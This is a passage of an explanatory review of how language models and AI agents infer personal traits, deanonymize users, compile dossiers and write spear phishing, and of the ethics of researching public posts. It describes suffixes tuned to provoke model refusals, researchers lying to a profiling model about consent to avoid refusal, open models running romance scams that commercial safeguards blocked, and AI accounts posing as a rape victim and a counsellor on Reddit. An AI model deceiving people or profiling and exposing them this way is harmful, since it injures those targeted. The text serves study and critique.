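Better protection consistently removed more of the comments' meaning, and the most private setting removed over half of it. Income stayed almost as easy to guess whichever method the researchers used, probably because there are only a few income brackets to choose from. GRASP costs little to run, but each round of checking and rewriting takes about 14 seconds, so five rounds take more than a minute per comment. It was trained to hide only eight attributes, and the researchers did not test it on others, such as health or political views.

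### Text that makes a model refuse

A user could also try to stop the model from answering. In 2023 the models in the Reddit test rarely refused. Google's refused most often, at 10.7% of requests, but many of the refused comments mentioned subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety rule. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for users to provoke refusals and combines it with rewriting.

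Their rewriting method gives the editing model the words the attacker relied on most and an explanation of how it reached its guess. This cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 34% on artificial comments, and from 79% to 30% on a small set of real Reddit comments. In one example from the paper, the rewrite removed almost everything that made the comment worth reading. A "bloke in Montreal" who loved James Bond as a teenager, particularly Sean Connery's films, becomes "a person in a city" who enjoyed some famous movies. The attacking model, possibly GPT-4o, had first guessed that the commenter was a man, partly because of his taste in films. After the rewrite, it guessed that the commenter was a woman.

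The second part of the defence adds a short string of text to the comment without changing the comment itself. A program starts with a handwritten string and randomly swaps pieces of it, keeping each change that makes a model more likely to begin its answer with "I". It then does the same to make the next word "cannot" or "apologize". On Llama and DeepSeek models that the researchers could run themselves, the added text alone reduced the share of correct guesses from about 50–57% to under 7%.

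That figure overstates how well the method works, because it counts every refusal as a failure for the attacker. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, the attacker's success rate is about 13–18%. The program also requires the probabilities the model assigns to each word, so the researchers could not use it against GPT-4o or Gemini. Attackers can also clean the text first. When GPT-4o removed anything that looked odd, one Llama model's accuracy rose from 0% to 34%, compared with 57% without any defence.

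Yan and colleagues report that the text added to the end of each post barely changes its meaning, with a similarity score of about 98%. But a program computed that score, and human followers would still see the odd string. For models that keep guessing after an initial refusal, the team offers a variant that steers them towards a wrong answer, such as the wrong gender. This hides the person's real details but creates a false profile, which can also do harm if somebody acts on it.

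### What artificial comments can prove

Several of these results come from SynthPAI, a collection of comments that language models wrote while playing invented people, much like the users of SopriBench. A model told to write as a 30-year-old taxi driver may include the clues that another model associates with taxi drivers. That could make the comments easier to profile than real ones and hide the kind of mistake that Lee found.

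The ranking of the defences is more trustworthy than the exact scores because each method was tested on the same comments. Yan's results on real Reddit text show a similar pattern, although they appear to come from only about 70 answers. Real users also have years of old posts, and rewriting new ones doesn't affect copies that others have already saved.

### Teaching people by profiling them

Yu and colleagues tried to make users more careful by letting them experience profiling. They built a small social network, The Neighborhood, and filled it with artificial users who posted and replied. The 262 participants believed they were testing a new platform. After at least five minutes of posting, liking and following, they learned the study's real purpose and could ask for a report in which GPT-4o guessed their age, gender, region and personality.

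Gender was correct in 78% of the 218 reports and age group in 43%. Some participants had typed their region into their profile, so the model did not always have to infer it. Participants with accurate reports said they were surprised, impressed or "freaked out". Some participants with inaccurate reports had given false details, and several were pleased that the model thought they were younger.

The exercise took 18 minutes on average and changed none of the participants' real posts, so it takes far less effort than rewriting them. Afterwards, 56.7% said they expected to think more carefully about what they do online. The researchers did not check whether they later did so, and people who have just seen a report about themselves may promise more than they end up doing.

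Thinking carefully may not be enough either, since the participants in Wang's survey knew they were looking for clues and still missed about half of them. A lesson might work better if it showed people which of their own posts led to each guess, as GraphProfiler can, but neither team tested that.

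## AI agents that name anonymous users and compile dossiers

Guessing an attribute narrows the search for a person but seldom identifies them. Suppose someone's comments suggest that she is a nurse in a city of 800,000 people. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, 8,000 candidates remain. Her approximate age might cut that to 320, and a hobby shared by one person in 100, such as beekeeping, to about three. Deanonymization is the further step of finding the real person behind a pseudonymous account, or another account that the same person runs.

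Until recently, identifying an anonymous user took either a patient investigator or data in neat tables. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a few films per person. Ordinary comments were mostly safe from such programs because they have no fixed format. Two studies from 2026, with three researchers in common, used AI agents, language models that can search the web and carry out many steps unaided. In one study the agents tried to find the name of the person behind a set of posts, and in the other they were given a name and gathered other information about that person.

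### From a Hacker News account to a name

Researchers testing an agent that identifies anonymous users need to know who those users are, but should not expose anyone who wants to stay anonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) therefore chose people who were not anonymous and anonymised them for the test. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised what each user had written, removing names, usernames, web addresses and anything else that would directly identify the person, but keeping broader facts such as a university, an age range or a hobby.

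The agent received the edited summary and searched the web for the person it described. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no answer for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Giving no answer instead of a wrong name makes the agent more useful to an attacker, who would have few wrong names to weed out.

The team ran the same kind of test on three smaller groups:

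| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users with a LinkedIn link | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 |
| Reddit users who had asked for advice on their careers | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 |
| Scientists interviewed about their use of AI | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2 |

The agent found less useful information on the career forum, probably because people there discussed software jobs in general terms and rarely mentioned an employer or a project.

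The scientists are the only people in the table whose identities someone else had tried to protect. The AI company Anthropic had interviewed 125 scientists and published partly redacted transcripts. Another researcher, Tianshi Li, had already identified six of them. Lermen's team had no answer key for this group and judged the matches by hand, so its count of nine is an estimate. These were interviews, not posts, but they show that the method can work even when people haven't been careless about their names.

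### Finding one account among 89,000

An agent on the open web is hard to study because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system and tested it on a fixed set of accounts. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles, the system had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An employer or stalker who knows who someone is and wants to read what she writes under another name faces the same task.

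In outline, the system has four stages:

1. Extract: a language model notes anything in the posts that might help to identify the author.
2. Search: a program compares these notes with those on every candidate and keeps the closest.
3. Reason: a language model studies the shortlist and chooses the likeliest candidate or none.
4. Calibrate: the system rates its confidence in each match, so that whoever runs it can throw out the doubtful ones.

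Because of the last stage, the share of people found depends on how many mistakes the attacker will put up with:

| Method | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| The Netflix method, adapted to careers | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the older Netflix method finds one person out of 987. The full system finds about 445, with roughly five wrong names among its answers. The jump from 0.1% overstates the improvement, since the Netflix method was designed for film ratings and handles career details badly. The rise from 4.4% to 45.1% is more informative. A similarity search can find people who resemble each other, such as two database engineers in Denver, but it takes something like judgement to notice that only one of them could have been at a particular company in a particular year.

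The system can also match people using posts unrelated to their work. In another test, the team split the film comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets, one from the main film forum and one from smaller forums. The system then had to match each user's two sets using only their opinions about films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This is a clear example of aggregation, since hardly anyone thinks of a film review as personal information.

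### Why real cases are harder

People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they probably mention their jobs and cities more freely than a whistleblower would. Removing the obvious identifiers afterwards does not correct for this difference. Splitting one person's history has a different weakness, because both halves come from the same site and account, while someone with a secret second account may behave differently there. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say their tests may overstate how many people an attacker would find.

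They argue, however, that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real cases, since a well-calibrated system has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an ordinary profile. That is plausible, but it does not save the precision figure, which depends on hits as well as errors. The paper gives a formula for this. Let π be the share of people who have a match among the candidates at all. Of those people, the system matches a share t correctly and a share m to the wrong account. Of the people with no match, it wrongly names a share f. Then:

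precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an agent names the right person for 50% of users who have a match, the wrong person for 2% of them, and someone for 2% of users who have no match. If every user has a match, 96% of the names it gives are correct. This precision falls to 71% if one user in ten has a match, and to 20% if one in 100 does. Most depression alerts were similarly wrong because the condition was rare.

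An attacker can demand more confidence before accepting a name. The researchers report that on Reddit histories split by date, a strict version of the system still found about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision, even when only one person in 10,000 had a match. That result extrapolates far beyond the data. To reach 90% precision, the system may wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people without a match, and the team tested only 5,000 of them. The team must have seen no errors in that test, but it could also have seen none if the true rate were 6 in 10,000. At that rate, more than 98% of the names would be wrong. The researchers note that the measure becomes unstable when matches are rare.

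The tests may also understate the risk. The system relied on what people said and largely ignored how they said it, so an attacker who also compared writing styles might do better, and stronger models have come out since. There is good evidence that someone who has written for years about her job and her town under one username can be found, but these tests provide little evidence about someone who opened a new account to post three careful messages.

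### What an investigation costs

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 December, describes an agent that writes dossiers on people whose names are already known, using sources that anyone can query online. The following details come from Antipov's (2026) report on the Russian site SecurityLab, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*. The team made dossiers on about 140 people who had agreed beforehand. A typical dossier ran to 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read theirs to the end and filled in a questionnaire rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average.

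To compare the agent with professionals, the researchers hired three private investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, and gave them 88 questions to answer about seven of the volunteers. The questions covered topics such as family, relationships and places of residence.

| Who answered | Questions right | Average cost per person investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, in about four hours | 55% | $284 |
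| Agent, small budget | 55% | $16 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 |

The paper's headline figure, that agents match professionals at one eighteenth of the cost, comes from the first two rows. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could answer.

Seven people is a small sample, and the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources, which may be where a good detective is most useful. They could use paid databases and AI tools, however, so the comparison was not between software and unaided people.

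The other well-known figure is less reliable. The volunteers estimated that a human would need a median of 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier. At $72 an hour, that would cost about $2,200, or 22 times what the agent cost, which is close to the measured ratio. But the volunteers were guessing about a job most of them had presumably never done, and clients wouldn't pay an investigator to write 12,800 words if two pages would answer their question.

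Even with generous allowances for all this, the fall in price is large. A budget of $10,000 pays for about 35 investigations at the professionals' rate and 625 at the agent's. This matters most to someone who wants to investigate many people, such as an employer screening applicants or a government with a list of critics. An obsessive former partner, who was already willing to spend 30 hours on one person, benefits mainly from the agent's skill.

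In September 2026, the facial recognition company Clearview was testing a similar tool that matches a face and then finds the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and social media accounts, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. Antipov's *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* (August 2026) describes tools that automatically connect leaked records, accounts and locations, which makes it easier for crowds to harass a stranger.

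An attacker could combine the two kinds of system, using an agent to put a name to an account for a few dollars and then compile a dossier on that name for about $100. If one name in ten is wrong, as in the Hacker News test, one dossier in ten would describe the wrong person.

### What came from posts and what did not

In the Hacker News test, all the clues came from what people had written on the site. The dossiers drew on a wider range of sources, which Antipov lists as social networks, official registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search old data leaks. The agent worked out one volunteer's address from his family's email domain, whose letters and digits stood for the street and house number. It also inferred time zones from the records that programmers leave when they change their code. Relatives and acquaintances had left other clues online.

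Paleka and colleagues therefore measured what a determined search of the whole web can reveal, and their scores do not separate out what came from public posts. A volunteer who had never used social media might still have received an uncomfortable dossier. Neither checking his posts nor using tools that trace a guess back to particular comments would have warned the man with the email domain.

The mixture of sources also weakens the defence that everything was already public. People choose to publish posts but not to appear in a property register, and a leaked customer database is available only because someone stole it.

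### When the findings are true

The agent worked out when one volunteer's relationships had begun and ended. Two of them overlapped, which the volunteer confirmed "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden", though neither set of dates was scandalous alone. Another volunteer had not expected the agent to link her to her father, a colonel, "since neither of us ever wrote this publicly". A third dossier included a father's disappearance from the family home years before, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know about. Antipov mentions a relative in a psychiatric institution.

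The affair is a debatable example of harm, because the deceived partner may have had a right to know. But the agent gives the same answer to a blackmailer, a journalist or a colleague, and the partner may not want any of them to learn it first. A home address is a clearer example, because revealing it doesn't correct a lie, and it may be the most dangerous detail in the dossier for someone in hiding.

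The volunteers could consent only for themselves. The second partner, the colonel, the missing man and the patient had not consented, yet some of the most sensitive findings were about them. Any study that examines people's family lives with their permission will have this problem. A commercial service would have it too, and would not have asked even the main subject for permission.

According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, 27% of the volunteers who rated their dossiers thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them. Most did not, which is somewhat reassuring about the average person. But the figure is probably least informative about the people at greatest risk, since someone hiding from a violent former husband is unlikely to volunteer to have an AI agent look for her.

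One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by thanking an invented girlfriend in a research paper, changing their birth year and home town on social media, and shifting the dates of an internship. Looking into the girlfriend used about 5% more of the agent's budget. The agent then wrote in the dossier that the subject was practising mild deliberate obfuscation. One attempt is weak evidence, but it suggests that planting a few lies may only attract attention.

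### When the findings are false

Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers. But when the researchers closely checked the material on 20 volunteers, they found that only about 3% of the claims were false, and they could not settle another 2%.

The two figures are consistent because a dossier contains so many claims. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with n claims has a 1 − 0.97ⁿ chance of containing at least one error. With 115 claims, that chance is 97%, and the dossier would contain three or four false claims on average. A dossier of 12,800 words probably makes more than 115 claims.

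Most of these errors are harmless. For example, the agent took a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat to be the profile of a volunteer's sister. But 爱范儿 reports that raters judged 13% of the false statements they assessed to be capable of major harm. If that share applied to the dossier with 115 claims, there would be roughly one seriously damaging falsehood for every two people investigated. In one case the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, a charge the volunteer thought could ruin a career.

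An accuracy score of 8.2 out of 10 may make the remaining errors more harmful. The person described in a dossier can tell which items are false, but an employer who checks a few and finds the school, street and former job correct has good reason to believe the rest. A rejected applicant who never sees the dossier cannot correct it.

An agent may also name the wrong person. Someone who has never used Hacker News may then have to answer for another person's opinions, and will find it hard to prove that the account isn't theirs. This is even harder if the two people live in the same city, share a profession and have had similar careers.

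### Scams written from Instagram posts

In November 2026 several news outlets warned that AI could turn people's Instagram posts into personalized scam emails. Knutsson (2026), in *AI phishing scams turn your social posts against you*, traced the finding to researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington. Their study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), had appeared in May. It tested how well language models could write spear phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to one person to obtain a password, money or personal details.

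The researchers picked 200 public Instagram accounts at random from a pool of 10,000 and collected 3,268 posts. Several models used these posts to generate more than 18,000 emails, which the team did not send. The researchers compared these emails with about 4,000 real phishing messages. People who judged examples of both found the AI-written ones less suspicious, and the AI-written emails did better on all eight of the study's measures.

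Posts after about the tenth added hardly any new information, and the researchers conclude that the models need only 10 to 15. An average profile mentioned eight or nine identifiable people, places, organisations and so on, while the emails contained between 17 and 50. The models had made up most of those in the emails, and only one or two real details, such as a musical hobby or a recent trip, came from the person's own posts.

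A scam of this kind needs much less information than a dossier. One true detail makes the message seem to come from someone who knows the recipient, and the sender can make up the rest. People can't easily protect themselves by posting carefully, because almost any harmless detail will do.

Sood (2026), in *AI can turn your Instagram posts into scam*, points out that the emails' high ratings do not mean everyone would fall for them. People asked to judge an email are also in a different frame of mind from people clearing their inbox. The AI-written messages differed from the real ones in fluency as well as in personal detail, so the comparison cannot show how much the Instagram posts contributed. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on phishing by language models, says it is still unclear whether real facts about a target work better than plausible invented ones.

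Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an experiment in which information from a target's social network raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. This is strong evidence that real details make phishing more effective, though a message that seems to come from a friend is a special case. Lermen and colleagues describe another experiment, in which AI agents gathered comprehensive public profiles of 88% of their targets and wrote emails that people clicked on about as often as those by human experts. More recently, researchers at Brigham Young University found that AI-written targeted scams fooled people more often than human-written ones, according to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*.

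Cost again matters at least as much as quality. A criminal could always read ten Instagram posts and write a convincing email, but could seldom do so for a thousand strangers in an afternoon. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) simulated romance scams, which take weeks of conversation, and estimated that AI agents cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. The safeguards of the leading commercial models blocked the scams, but medium-sized models that anyone can download carried them out.

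The Instagram researchers gave two ethical grounds for using the 200 accounts: they collected only what the users had made public, and they sent no emails. Sending no emails did protect the users. But the other ground repeats the "already public" defence, and the researchers' own results show why account holders might object.

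## Collecting tweets for research without consent

Academic researchers also usually justify using tweets on the grounds that they are "already public". Wu's depression study and the search for home addresses both used posts by people who didn't know about the research. American ethics rules generally allow this, although surveys suggest that most users would like to be asked.

### How researchers built their collections

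A researcher studying flu could write a short program that used Twitter's API to save every tweet containing the word "flu" as it appeared, along with its links and its author's profile. Within weeks, the program could build a corpus, a large collection of posts for analysis, with millions of tweets.

Twitter had fewer users than Facebook but offered researchers far more public data. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci therefore called it the field's "model organism", comparing it to the fruit fly in biology. Most platforms' APIs supply posts only in real time, according to *Researcher Views and Practices around Informing, Getting Consent, and Sharing Research Outputs* (Proferes and Walker, 2020). Researchers studying an earthquake or a riot must therefore start collecting at once, and can't ask permission from people who haven't posted yet. Proferes told a reporter that anyone who tweets publicly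 is "part of a data set somewhere" (Penn State's *Your Tweets Are Somehow Worthy Of Scientific Study*).

Zimmer and Proferes (2014) analysed 382 publications from 2006 to 2012 in *A topology of Twitter research*, and only about 4% mentioned ethics review. Some of the other projects may have gone through review without reporting it. When Proferes and Walker surveyed 52 researchers who used public Twitter data, 27 of the 48 who answered a question about ethics review had taken such work to an ethics board at least once. But researchers who volunteer for a survey about ethics probably care about it more than most, and those who had sought review once may have left many other projects unreviewed.

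### Why ethics boards allowed it

American universities that accept federal research money must have an ethics board, called an institutional review board, to oversee research on human subjects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a living person becomes a human subject in either of two ways:

- A researcher obtains information about the person by interacting with them or intervening in their life. Any communication counts as interaction.
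- A researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information that identifies the person.

Private information includes behaviour where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. It also includes information that someone gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay unpublished, such as a medical record. A researcher who downloads a public tweet has no contact with its author, and many boards consider the tweet public. On that reading, the research has no human subjects and does not need review.

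Even research on private information may be exempt if it is secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*, such research needs no consent if the information is "publicly available". In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Research Using Publicly Available Data*, this means anything the general public can get without special permission, including anything searchable online, but not social media data that its owner has marked private.

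Researchers can also qualify by recording the information so that nobody can readily identify the people in it, provided they don't contact them or try to re-identify them. This option protects people better, because a researcher who relies on public availability alone may keep the usernames.

The rule doesn't handle inference well. A researcher who works out from public tweets that a named woman is pregnant has arguably "generated" private information about her. But the definition of private information concerns how she behaved and what she provided, both of which were public. A board that checks only whether the tweets were public won't consider the inferred pregnancy. Some universities recognise the problem of aggregation. UMBC's *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information*, for example, tells researchers to contact the ethics office if combining public datasets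 could make people easier to identify.

Boards also disagree with each other. A study cited by Proferes and Walker found no consensus among board staff about which social media projects to review. In a discussion on an internet researchers' mailing list, *Including screennames with tweets* (2018), one scholar reported that her board treated public tweets like media content. Another contributor compared Twitter to a public space, where he said social scientists may watch people without their consent as long as they don't identify anyone. His comparison supports collecting tweets but counts against printing usernames.

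These are American rules. European data protection law also covers public posts, and Belgium's regulator later fined an organisation that had published a classification of Twitter accounts.

### What Twitter users think

For *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, Fiesler and Proferes (2018) surveyed Twitter users in July 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, paying them $1.50 each. They analysed the answers of 268 people who mainly used public accounts. Another 100 respondents, who mainly used protected accounts, were less favourable to research throughout.

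About 61% of the 268 respondents had not known that researchers use tweets. The abstract's claim that "few" had known is an exaggeration, since 39% had. About 43% thought that researchers were not allowed to use a tweet without permission, and most of these believed that doing so would break researchers' own ethical rules. But Twitter's privacy policy listed universities among the organisations that might receive public tweets.

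Respondents then rated how they would feel about various uses of one of their own tweets:

| What happens to the tweet | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| A program analyses it and no researcher reads it | 17% |
| Researchers analyse it along with millions of others | 21% |
| A paper quotes it without the username | 26% |
| A researcher reads it | 37% |
| Researchers analyse it along with a few dozen others | 47% |
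| A paper quotes it with the username | 56% |
| Researchers use it after the author has deleted it | 64% |
| Nobody ever tells the author | 67% |

Of the respondents, 57% said that the subject of the study could also change how they felt. Some worried about personal or embarrassing tweets, and one said he would be more forgiving of research for a conservative cause. Age, gender, education and time spent on Twitter made no clear difference.

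About 65% of respondents said researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission. But if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53% said they would agree, only 14% said they would refuse, and the rest said it would depend. Most apparently wanted a say in the research and did not want to stop it.

The answers are less reassuring about inference. Respondents were most relaxed about a computer program reading their tweets, but programs find patterns that human readers miss. Respondents may have been thinking about the embarrassment of a person reading their tweets, not about what a program could infer. Almost half were uncomfortable with researchers using their entire Twitter history, which is the kind of data profiling works best on.

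The sample was small, 93% American and 60% male, with an average age of 32. Its members did research tasks for money, so they may like research more than other users do. But just before the questions about how they felt, they were told that people whose tweets are used are usually never informed, which may have made them more critical. The situations in the survey were also hypothetical. Fiesler and Proferes point out that people who don't want to be studied won't answer any survey of this kind.

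Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya cite the 2018 survey and a 2021 study by Gilbert and colleagues as evidence that users are generally uncomfortable with undeclared research. Neither study can show how many users would object to a particular project.

### Quoted tweets

Many respondents accepted being quoted as long as the paper left out their username. But anyone who pastes a quoted tweet into a search engine may find the original. *Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) tested how often this works, using the quotations in 112 population health papers from 2015 and 2016 that had analysed tweets.

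Of the 112 papers, 81 (72%) quoted at least one tweet. In 68 of those 81 (84%), the team traced at least one quotation to the account that posted it. The share of individual tweets that can be traced may be lower, since 84% is the share of papers. Twenty-three papers printed a username. Only one of the 112 reported getting consent to reveal anyone's identity, although these were health studies, in which a quotation can link a person to a diagnosis or drug use.

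Ayers and colleagues argue that this broke the standards of medical journal editors, which allow identifying details only when they are scientifically essential and the person has agreed in writing. They want researchers to report only overall findings, and editors to reject papers that identify people needlessly. The papers in their sample would lose little under these rules, since all of them were about populations, but in a study of how patients describe pain or how racists tell jokes, readers need to see the wording to judge the interpretation.

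Researchers who need examples can ask the few people they want to quote for permission. They can also paraphrase tweets or blend several into one, though readers then have to trust that the paraphrase is fair. Fiesler and Proferes recommend against quoting tweets word for word without a reason.

Paraphrasing a tweet stops people from finding its author with a search engine, but an AI agent may still be able to identify them. Lermen's agent identified most of the Hacker News users it was tested on from edited summaries of their posts. Those summaries covered each person's whole history, so a single paraphrased tweet about a headache is still fairly safe to publish, but a detailed portrait of one anonymous user isn't.

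### Deleted tweets

A deleted tweet disappears from Twitter but stays in every corpus that already contains it. Deletion is common, as the recheck of the 2020 election tweets showed. Twitter's rules for developers prohibited the use of deleted content, but the company could not see what researchers had on their hard drives.

In conference slides, the linguist Rachael Tatman (2018) notes that American courts accept social media posts as evidence, and that a subpoena can force researchers to hand over their data. She adds that someone could use a corpus of tweets in a minority language to target its speakers. More broadly, she warns that nobody knows which data will become sensitive later. A harmless post about a protest or a pregnancy can become dangerous if the law or government changes.

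One remedy is to share only the tweets' ID numbers, or the program that collected the tweets. Another team then downloads the tweets again and receives only those that still exist. This respects deletion, but the second team works with different data. If people delete their angriest tweets first, a repeat of an election study will find less anger than the original did. The method also requires platforms to let outsiders download posts cheaply, and platforms have withdrawn much of that access.

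Deleting a tweet does not remove it from a published paper that quotes it. Researchers can delete a tweet from their dataset at any time, but they have to decide whether to quote it before they know whether its author will regret posting it.

### Consent from a million people

Researchers can ask ten people for permission to quote them, but Twitter gave researchers no practical way to message millions of users for consent. In Proferes and Walker's survey of researchers, only three reported that a review board had ever required consent before collection, and one reported that a board had required it afterwards. Six of 45 had sought consent without being required to, usually because they wanted to quote someone. Ten of 46 had told users about the research in some other way.

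Some of the researchers wanted tools for notifying people in bulk, but others feared that people told a scientist had collected their posts might become anxious or write differently. A few also worried that if some researchers sent notices voluntarily, everyone would be expected to.

The scientific objection to requiring consent is that people who agree may differ from those who don't. Suppose 10% of the 100,000 users in a corpus are depressed, and 10% of the depressed users agree to take part, compared with 20% of the others. The study would then include 1,000 depressed users and 18,000 others. Depressed users would make up 5.3% of participants, about half their true share, and a larger corpus would not correct the error.

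A consent requirement would also let people veto research about their own misconduct. A study of harassment would include only harassers who agreed to take part. And researchers who use tweets to detect earthquakes or follow an epidemic can't wait for replies. Despite their findings, Fiesler and Proferes think banning research on public posts would be as bad as using the posts indiscriminately.

These arguments are strong for studies that count or map tweets, but weaker for studies that draw conclusions about individuals. Such studies often need only a few hundred people, and De Choudhury's team recruited that many with their consent. The arguments also don't justify leaving people uninformed afterwards. Researchers can publish a notice under the hashtag they studied, send people the paper and remove the data of anyone who objects. One respondent to Proferes and Walker reported that after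 European data protection law changed in 2018, a national data review board began requiring researchers to explain their studies publicly and let people withdraw.

### People with more to lose

The case for asking is strongest when exposure could do serious damage. In June 2024 a British team published a paper on how people experience a diagnosis of schizophrenia, using anonymised posts from the Reddit forum r/schizophrenia. The forum required researchers to get its moderators' approval, and the team had not contacted them. After complaints, the authors apologised for causing distress and retracted the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*

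A moderator said that speaking even semi-anonymously is "no small feat" for someone who struggles with paranoia. Learning that strangers had been studying the forum could harm such a person by confirming a frightening belief, even if no one was identified.

Some of Retraction Watch's readers thought the retraction absurd. One compared the posts to letters to a newspaper, which historians study without asking. Another doubted that a group could make decisions for its anonymous members. The second objection is serious, because moderators are volunteers whom the members may never have chosen. The forum's moderators polled users afterwards, and the users kept the approval rule. But the rule already existed when the researchers collected the posts, so they ignored a stated request that people who write to a newspaper have not made.

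The moderators also introduced a tag that users could display to opt out of research, but nobody used it and the moderators later removed it. Perhaps few members objected to properly approved studies, or members did not want to stand out by displaying the tag. Either way, the lack of opt-outs is poor evidence that members consented.

The best-known guidance comes from the Association of Internet Researchers, which published the third version of its ethical guidelines in 2020. The association acknowledges how difficult informed consent can be and sets no single rule about it. It urges researchers to reduce harm at each stage, from choosing a question and processing sensitive data to storing, combining and publishing the results. This flexibility suits a field in which the same software can count flu tweets or profile patients, but it leaves the judgement to people who want their project to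 go ahead. Journals may not set a single rule either. Springer Nature, which published the schizophrenia paper, told Retraction Watch that it had no universal policy and assessed each paper separately.

### A million Bluesky posts

Bluesky, a rival to Twitter, has a public feed that lets any program collect all new posts. On 26 November 2024 Daniel van Strien, who worked at the AI platform Hugging Face, published a dataset of one million posts from this feed for machine learning research. The dataset linked each post to its author's permanent identifier, and Candid.Technology's *One million Bluesky public posts released on Hugging Face* reported that there was also a tool for finding a particular user's posts.

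Hundreds of people replied angrily that he had taken their posts without permission. He removed the dataset the next day and apologised, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes death threats from some critics and AI developers who no longer felt welcome on the site.

The withdrawal did little for users' privacy. Within about a week, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported on larger Bluesky datasets, including one of almost 300 million posts. The feed remained open, so anyone could make another dataset. The protest worked against a named person who announced what he was doing and cared what users thought, but it may have led others to collect posts without announcing it.

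Indiana University shares similar material more cautiously in its *BlueSky Day 1 Archive*, which contains everything visible on Bluesky from November 2022 to about the end of April 2024, including personal details. Researchers have to request access and describe their purpose, and the university advises them to seek ethics review. The people who wrote these posts did not consent either, but the procedure at least creates a record of who has the posts and why.

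Much of the anger in November 2024 was about AI companies training on people's posts without paying for them. It is hard to tell how many of the protesters would have objected to a sociologist counting the same posts.

### AI accounts on a debate forum

A few months later, researchers linked to the University of Zurich caused a worse dispute by using people's posting histories to argue with them. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which had almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They award a symbol called a delta to a reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025 the researchers ran AI accounts there without telling anyone. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked:

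1. A program assigned each suitable post at random to one of three groups.
2. In the personalised group, a language model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
3. Language models wrote 16 possible replies, using the inferred traits in the personalised group.
4. Another model chose the best reply in a knockout tournament.
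5. After a delay of between ten minutes and three hours, an account that appeared to belong to a person posted the reply.

The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content, but *META*, the moderators' statement to members (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In their instructions to the profiling model, the researchers also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They probably did this to stop the model from refusing.

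| Who replied | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 2.7% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9.0% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI that saw the post and the inferred traits | 18.0% |

The profiles made almost no difference to the results. The results cover 478 posts, so if the three groups were about equal in size, the gap between 16.8% and 18.0% is roughly two people. A study would need about 16,000 posts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference that small. The team profiled people without their knowledge, and the experiment was far too small to show whether such a slight advantage was real.

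The lead over ordinary users is much larger but hard to interpret. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded more than half because those posts were later deleted. Some of the accounts also claimed experiences that no AI has had, and a forum user may award a delta to a survivor's testimony for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument.

### Who was responsible

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. They apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's members on 26 April.

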